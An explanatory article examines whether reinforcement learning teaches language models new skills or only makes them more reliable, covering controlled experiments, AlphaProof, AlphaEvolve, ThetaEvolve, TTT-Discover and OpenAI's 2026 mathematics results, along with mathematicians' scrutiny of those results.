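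When type B problems made up none or only 0.1% of the pretraining data, reinforcement learning failed to transfer the skill to type B. With 1%, pass@128 rose by up to 60 points, and the trained model could solve type B problems with as many as 20 operations, although it had never seen a worked solution to a long one. Zhang and colleagues found that many of the correct solutions to long type B problems differed in structure from type A solutions, so the model was not just copying type A solutions and changing the nouns.

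For a model trained on 10 billion tokens, 1% is about 100 million tokens, and the experiment doesn't show whether the share or the total amount matters. Models trained without type B problems may also never have learned the words in them, because they had no other training data. A large commercial model's training data contain almost every ordinary word many times, so the 1% threshold can't apply directly to it. The more general finding, that a model needs some familiarity with a subject before rewards can help, is more likely to hold.

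Supervised training can also prepare a model for harder problems. Zhang and colleagues tried mid-training, an extra stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning in which the model trains on worked solutions to problems at the edge of its competence. With the same total compute, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. Giving most of the compute to reinforcement learning worked best on those problems, while giving most of it to mid-training produced the best single-attempt accuracy on problems at the edge.

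### What the models started with

In all three experiments, reinforcement learning built something from parts that the model already had.

| Experiment | Present before reinforcement learning | Built during it | Not learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| String functions | Each function separately | Nested functions, including deeper nesting than in training | Countdown, without earlier Countdown training |
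| DELTA puzzles | General programming knowledge, and the rules of the language in the prompt | Correct programs for a family the model had always failed | PREPEND |
| Models from scratch | Problems of up to 10 operations | Problems of up to 20 operations | Type B stories, with little or no earlier exposure |

None of these models learned a skill without building blocks. This holds even for DELTA, whose base model never solved a HAS puzzle but could write partly correct programs and had learned what a finite state machine was. The closest test of learning with nothing to build on used models that had seen no type B stories, and those models failed.

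This doesn't prove that building blocks are always necessary, and Yuan and colleagues explicitly avoid claiming so. They leave open whether reinforcement learning could teach basic skills and their combinations together. AlphaGo Zero started from random play, but one side wins every game of Go, whereas a model can fail every attempt at an arithmetic problem.

The three experiments also support different kinds of novelty. Nesting functions and solving longer arithmetic problems combine known skills. The program for BRRR is closer to a new procedure because the base model never produced a working program, although people have known the method for decades.

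### From small experiments to large models

There is some evidence that practising combinations also helps larger models. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined ordinary mathematics problems in pairs, so that the answer to the first became an input to the second. It compared models trained by reinforcement learning on these pairs with models trained the same way on the original problems, and tested both on chains of three.

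| Model size | Practice on single problems | Practice on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

The gain on chains longer than those in training resembles Yuan and colleagues' result, in a model almost four times as large. But these scores are averages over eight attempts, and models that hadn't practised on pairs already solved many of the chains. *Composition-RL* therefore supports the claim that practice on pairs generalises, but it can't show that larger models gained new abilities.

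Large models are trained on text about far more subjects than the models in the experiments, so they are more likely to have the basic skills that a new task needs. Their training data also contain more solutions, which leaves fewer useful combinations of skills for reinforcement learning to discover. The experiments used generated tasks, so the researchers knew exactly which skills each problem needed and could check every answer. As Yuan and colleagues acknowledge, real reasoning problems rarely divide into skills so clearly.

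Another important difference is the amount of closely related practice. Sun and colleagues had 742 training puzzles that could all be solved by the same method, and a typical run of 1,000 steps took about three days on 16 GPUs. In a large mixed training set, a model might meet each kind of very hard problem only occasionally. Its first successes would be too far apart to build on, and a researcher who saw no improvement after several hundred steps might stop training before the improvement came. For an unsolved research problem, there may be no set of similar problems to practise on.

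## Has reinforcement learning produced results that were new to people?

In those experiments, the models learned things that people already knew. A harder goal is to produce a result that nobody had found, such as a proof of an open conjecture.

Several AI systems have produced results that were new to people. Each one generates many candidates, scores them and keeps the best, which are the three steps Sutton requires for discovery. In some of these systems, the model's parameters stay fixed while it works on the problem, so the result came from a search that used abilities the model already had. In others, the parameters change, and reinforcement learning may have contributed to the result.

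### AlphaProof and the mathematics olympiad

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. A network with 3 billion parameters reads an unfinished proof, suggests next steps and estimates how many more steps the proof needs. A search procedure similar to AlphaGo Zero's then explores the promising sequences of steps. The system loses one point for each step, which encourages short proofs.

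AlphaProof's network first trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then on about 300,000 steps from proofs written by people. Reinforcement learning needed far more problems than anyone had written in Lean, so a language model translated about 1 million problems written in ordinary language into about 80 million formal statements. Even a bad translation was useful, because AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove the resulting statement without anyone supplying the answer. This stage took about 80,000 TPU-days, the equivalent of 4,000 of Google's AI chips running for 20 days.

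The final version of AlphaProof solved about 30% of past International Mathematical Olympiad problems with only 300 search simulations per problem. Versions from earlier in training couldn't reach that level even with far more search. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the base model usually caught up when it had enough attempts. AlphaProof's training differed from GRPO in several ways that might explain the different result, including its use of search, its value estimates and its very large supply of problems.

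If search fails on a hard problem, AlphaProof can train further to solve that one problem. A generator writes many variants of it, such as simpler or more general versions, and the network practises on those. This is one way to provide practice for an unsolved problem that may have no similar problems available. The table shows how many problems AlphaProof solved with different amounts of computing. The Putnam is a competition for undergraduates.

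| Method and average computing per problem | Past olympiad problems | Putnam problems |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants, 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants, 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Hubert and colleagues conclude that training on variants achieves much more than additional search can. But the training used 500 TPU-days, 1,000 times as much computing as the 12 TPU-hours of search. Increasing search 360-fold, from 2 TPU-minutes to 12 TPU-hours, raised the score on each benchmark by 10 to 12 points. If each further doubling had kept adding as many points, 500 TPU-days of search would have reached about 56% and 53%, not far below the scores with training. The gains from search may well level off before then, but these figures don't show whether they would.

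Google DeepMind (2024) announced in July that AlphaProof and a separate geometry system had together reached silver-medal standard at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. AlphaProof solved three of them, including one that only five human contestants solved, and failed on both combinatorics problems. Each solution took two to three days of training on variants of the problem, far longer than the contestants had. For problems that asked for an answer as well as a proof, a Gemini model supplied hundreds of possible answers, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones. The geometry system solved the remaining problem, which brought the total to 28 points out of 42, one short of gold.

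None of this was new mathematics, because the people who set an olympiad problem already know how to solve it. Hubert and colleagues add that competition problems draw on a fixed set of concepts, while research often requires new ones.

### AlphaEvolve and search around a fixed model

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, has produced results that were new to people without updating its language models. Wang, Su and colleagues (2025) summarise the procedure in *ThetaEvolve*. People write a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator that scores solutions. AlphaEvolve then picks earlier programs from a database and prompts a group of Gemini models to improve one of them. The evaluator scores the new program, which goes into the database, and the cycle repeats.

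One of its targets was a problem that Paul Erdős posed in 1955. The problem is to divide the numbers from 1 to $2n$ into two sets of equal size, $A$ and $B$, so that the most common difference $a-b$ between a number $a$ in $A$ and a number $b$ in $B$ occurs as few times as possible. With the numbers 1 to 4, the sets {1, 2} and {3, 4} give a difference of −2 twice, but {1, 4} and {2, 3} give each difference only once.

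For large $n$, the lowest possible count is a fixed fraction of $n$, and mathematicians had shown that this fraction lies between 0.379005 and 0.380927. Finding a better way to divide the numbers lowers the upper limit. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) reports that AlphaEvolve lowered it to 0.380924. The improvement was tiny but new, and anyone can check it by calculating the score.

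AlphaEvolve's discoveries came from search, with help from people. Wang and colleagues note that the advice in the prompt can make a large difference to its results. Reinforcement learning may still have contributed, because the Gemini models' earlier training may have included it.

### ThetaEvolve

Wang and colleagues added reinforcement learning to this kind of search in ThetaEvolve, which uses GRPO to update one small open model while the model works on an open problem. At each step, ThetaEvolve picks 32 earlier solutions from a database of programs, and the model writes 16 attempts to improve each one. The reward is the evaluator's score, with a penalty for copying a program already in the database. Its version of GRPO uses DAPO's higher upper clipping limit and no KL penalty.

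ThetaEvolve set two records using a model of 8 billion parameters that DeepSeek had distilled from a version of R1. One was for packing 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. ThetaEvolve's total was 2.63598308, compared with 2.63586276 for AlphaEvolve and 2.63598283 for another system, ShinkaEvolve. But with its parameters fixed, the same model also beat AlphaEvolve.

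The second record was for an autocorrelation inequality. The goal is to minimise the greatest overlap between a function and its shifted mirror image, for a function with a fixed area on a fixed interval. ThetaEvolve lowered the best known value from 1.503164 to 1.503133, but it started from AlphaEvolve's solution and mostly made small adjustments. Neither record therefore shows that reinforcement learning was necessary.

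Comparisons within the study are more informative. The table gives the best score from three runs with training and three without. The runs without training produced at least 50% more programs.

| Problem | Model size | With training | Without training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing (higher is better) | 1.5 billion | 2.5225 | 2.2491 |
| Circle packing (higher is better) | 8 billion | 2.6359857 | 2.6359834 |
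| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher is better) | 8 billion | 0.9469 | 0.9434 |
| Third autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 8 billion | 1.4930 | 1.5084 |

(These circle-packing scores allow an error of one millionth, so they are slightly higher than the strict record.)

Training helped every time. On circle packing, it helped the small model much more than the larger one, but the small model never came close to the record. That model, the second version of ProRL, had already been through long reinforcement learning.

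Wang and colleagues also took the small model after 150 steps of practice on circle packing, froze its parameters and ran the search again. It improved its programs faster than the original model, even on problems it had not practised. This suggests it had learned something general about improving programs. Rewarding the model only for writing edits in the right format did not help, so it had learned more than the format.

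When every attempt had to start from the original simple program, GRPO did worse than a fixed model that could build on earlier solutions. A model will almost never write a record-breaking program in one attempt, so it needs intermediate solutions to work from, much as a model learning a six-step task needs to practise the steps separately.

### Training for one exceptional result

Yuksekgonul and colleagues argue that GRPO has the wrong objective for discovery. It trains a model to raise its average reward, which makes sense if people will use the trained model many times. In a search for a record, only the best attempt matters, so a policy that beats the record once and fails nearly every other time is better than one that reliably equals the record.

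Their method, TTT-Discover, therefore maximises

$$J_\beta(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s)}\left[e^{\beta R(y)}\right]\right],$$

where $s$ is the earlier solution that the model starts from, $y$ is its attempt to improve it and $R(y)$ is the score. Here $\beta$ controls how strongly training favours the best attempts, and has nothing to do with the weight of a KL penalty. When $\beta$ is close to zero, the objective amounts to the average reward. When it is very large, only the best attempt counts. Leaving aside a separate KL penalty, the advantage of an attempt is

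$$A(y)=\frac{e^{\beta R(y)}}{\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta R}\right]}-1.$$

Suppose that four of eight rollouts fail and score 0, three equal the record and score 1, and one beats the record and scores 1.1. GRPO gives the three that equal the record an advantage of +0.95 and the record-breaker +1.14, so it reinforces them almost equally. With $\beta$ at 20, the new formula gives the record-breaker +4.69 and the other three −0.23, so training now discourages attempts that only equal the record.

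No single value of $\beta$ worked well everywhere. A large $\beta$ made training unstable early on, and a small $\beta$ gave too little weight to the slight improvements available later. TTT-Discover therefore adjusts $\beta$ for each starting solution by limiting how far the reweighted policy can move from the current one.

The method also chooses which earlier solution to build on, by picking the one with the highest value of

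$$Q(s)+c\,P(s)\,\frac{\sqrt{1+T}}{1+n(s)}.$$

Here $Q(s)$ is the best score so far among attempts that started from $s$, and $P(s)$ is higher for solutions that rank near the top. $n(s)$ is the number of times the search has already built on $s$ or its descendants, $T$ is the total number of such expansions and $c$ is a constant. The second term keeps the search from returning to the same few solutions. Like the training objective, $Q(s)$ depends on the best result rather than the average.

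### What TTT-Discover found

Yuksekgonul and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI that had already learned to reason at length. For each problem, they used LoRA to train a small set of added parameters for 50 steps of 512 rollouts, which cost about $500. As a control, they sampled the same number of answers (25,600) from the original model and kept the best.

| Problem | Best human result | Best earlier AI result | Best of 25,600 without training | TTT-Discover |
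|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős's problem (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.50973 | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| GPU program, microseconds on an H100 chip (lower is better) | 1,371 | none | 5,390 | 1,161 |
| Fishing-net programming contest (higher is better) | 566,997 | 558,026 | 554,171 | 567,062 |
| Removing noise from cell data (higher is better) | 0.64 | none | 0.62 | 0.71 |

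On Erdős's problem, TTT-Discover improved on AlphaEvolve's bound by 16 times as much as AlphaEvolve had improved on the best human bound. With 25,600 attempts, the original model also beat AlphaEvolve's bound, by six times as much as AlphaEvolve had improved on the human one. Repeated sampling alone was therefore enough to produce a result that was new to people, though it did not beat the best human result on the other problems in the table.

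In the programming contest, TTT-Discover led by only 65 points out of more than half a million, and its run began from another AI system's program that would have placed fifth. In the noise-removal task, a fixed-model search based on AlphaEvolve scored 0.70, almost as much as TTT-Discover. TTT-Discover also set no record on some problems. It reached 0.959 on the second autocorrelation inequality, below AlphaEvolve's 0.961, and only matched the best circle packings. In a second GPU contest, it did not beat the leading human program.

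Outside experts reviewed the results. Davide Torlo, a mathematician at Sapienza University of Rome, confirmed that the two mathematical records are easy to check. Eric Sun of MIT was more cautious about the cell data, since a better benchmark score may not lead to better biology.

The sampling control leaves out both the training and the reuse of earlier solutions, so it can't show which one mattered. For the GPU program, Yuksekgonul and colleagues also tested the two separately.

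| Training | Reuse of earlier solutions | Best time in microseconds |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 5,352 |
| For the average reward | No | 5,329 |
| For the best attempts | No | 5,274 |
| None | Yes | 2,061 |
| For the average reward | Yes | 1,986 |
| For the best attempts | Yes | 1,203 |

Training without reuse achieved almost nothing, and reuse without training fell well short of the best human time of 1,371. Combining them beat that time, but only when training favoured the best attempts. This is the clearest evidence so far that reinforcement learning can contribute to a result that no person had. However, the evidence comes from one problem, and the table shows the best program from each run, so luck may account for some of the differences.

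The methods behind these results were mostly familiar. For the first autocorrelation inequality, the model's programs used linear programming, a standard optimisation technique, following ideas from an earlier paper by mathematicians. The organisers of the GPU contest wrote that the winning program used a strategy similar to the best human one but carried it out better. The solutions, however, were new. The best human solution to Erdős's problem was a function with 51 steps, while TTT-Discover's had 600 steps and was asymmetric. The model wrote a program to search for those 600 values rather than writing them itself.

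*Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) found that with ordinary GRPO at test time, performance on its programming tasks peaked after one or two updates and then fell, because the model became too narrow. The goal was good performance with only 320 rollouts, so the result doesn't contradict the success of a longer search for one record. The paper also criticises TTT-Discover for lacking a comparison with sampling that uses equal compute. The comparison with 25,600 answers largely meets this objection, although it matches only the number of answers and leaves out the extra compute used by the updates.

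*CURIO* (October 2026) compares its own method with ThetaEvolve, TTT-Discover and a search that leaves the model unchanged, and describes search and learning as complementary. TTT-Discover works only with graded scores. A proof is normally scored as right or wrong, so the method can't yet use partial progress towards one.

### Open problems and frontier models

In 2026, OpenAI's most capable models produced proofs as well as better numerical results. An earlier claim shows why people need to check whether such results are new. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had found existing solutions in the literature. On the website that listed the problems, "open" meant only that the mathematician who runs it didn't know of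 a solution.

The later claims are better supported. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes an AI-generated disproof in May 2026 of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, and ten further results from August by an early version of a model called Astra. Quartz (2026) reports that all ten came with complete Lean proofs. The programmer Willison (2026) points out that OpenAI said each solution cost under $2,000 but did not say how many other problems it had spent money on without success.

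In September, OpenAI claimed that an unreleased model had solved a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that finding the solution took 88 hours, and formalising and verifying it took 17 more. Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denied.

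On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question in theoretical computer science. On average, a result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

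OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others.

Lean proofs cover about 42% of the main results, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). A Lean proof is strong evidence that a theorem is true as stated in Lean, but people still have to check that the Lean statement matches the original problem. A formal proof also doesn't establish that a result is new or important, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026).

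Mathematicians have only begun to read the manuscripts. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London went through 30 in number theory, his own field. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that only seven seemed relevant to him and only one had been verified in Lean. He expects other mathematicians to take time to accept the results. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told *Scientific American* that he expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

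Opinions vary widely on the writing and the importance of the work. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of the texts if a stranger had emailed them to him. Michael Douglas of Harvard called the release the start of a new era for mathematics. The independent advisory group that OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the findings.

These results are good evidence that language models can now find and prove things that people had not. The ten August results alone support this, provided the Lean statements are faithful and nobody had proved the theorems before. It is far less certain how many of the October results will survive scrutiny. The strength of the evidence also depends on how the problems were selected. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands. Certain questions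 are so specialised that some mathematicians suspect the model chose them itself.

### Which stage of training deserves the credit?

To credit reinforcement learning with a discovery, researchers need to run the same search with the model as it was before that training.

| System | Do the parameters change during work on the problem? | Were results new to people? | Comparison without that training |
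|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof | Yes, on variants of the problem | No | Search with much less computing |
| AlphaEvolve | No | Yes | Does not apply |
| ThetaEvolve | Yes | Yes, by tiny margins | Yes, with more programs |
| TTT-Discover | Yes | Yes | Yes, with equal sampling |
| OpenAI's unreleased model | Not known | Probably, but mostly unchecked | None published |

Even the comparison for TTT-Discover covers only the last 50 steps of training. The original gpt-oss-120b already knew linear programming and could write working GPU code, and the experiment doesn't show whether it learned these things in pretraining or later.

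The available information doesn't show how much reinforcement learning contributed to the 2026 proofs. OpenAI has not named the model behind the October manuscripts or published its prompts. It released estimates of the computing used and summaries of some of the reasoning, but not an account of how it trained the model. The results could be due to better pretraining text, a larger network, worked solutions from another model, more reinforcement learning or more time to think. A model that reasons for hours can try an approach, find a mistake and start again, which is a kind of search within one answer.

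OpenAI told *Scientific American* that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Sutherland, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, said people should treat such claims as unverified until they can use the model and replicate its results. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports an earlier claim that an internal model had resolved more than 100 open problems "in less than a month of training". If the model was still training while it solved them, practice on some problems may have helped it solve others, as in test-time reinforcement learning. The phrase might equally mean that OpenAI tested the model after a month of training.

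Proof that reinforcement learning was responsible for new results would not show that it created a new ability, because it could also produce them by making the model more reliable at problems it could already sometimes solve. Suppose a base model solves each of 4,000 open problems once in 1,000 attempts. With one attempt at each, it would solve about four. If reinforcement learning raised the success rate to one in ten, it would solve about 400.
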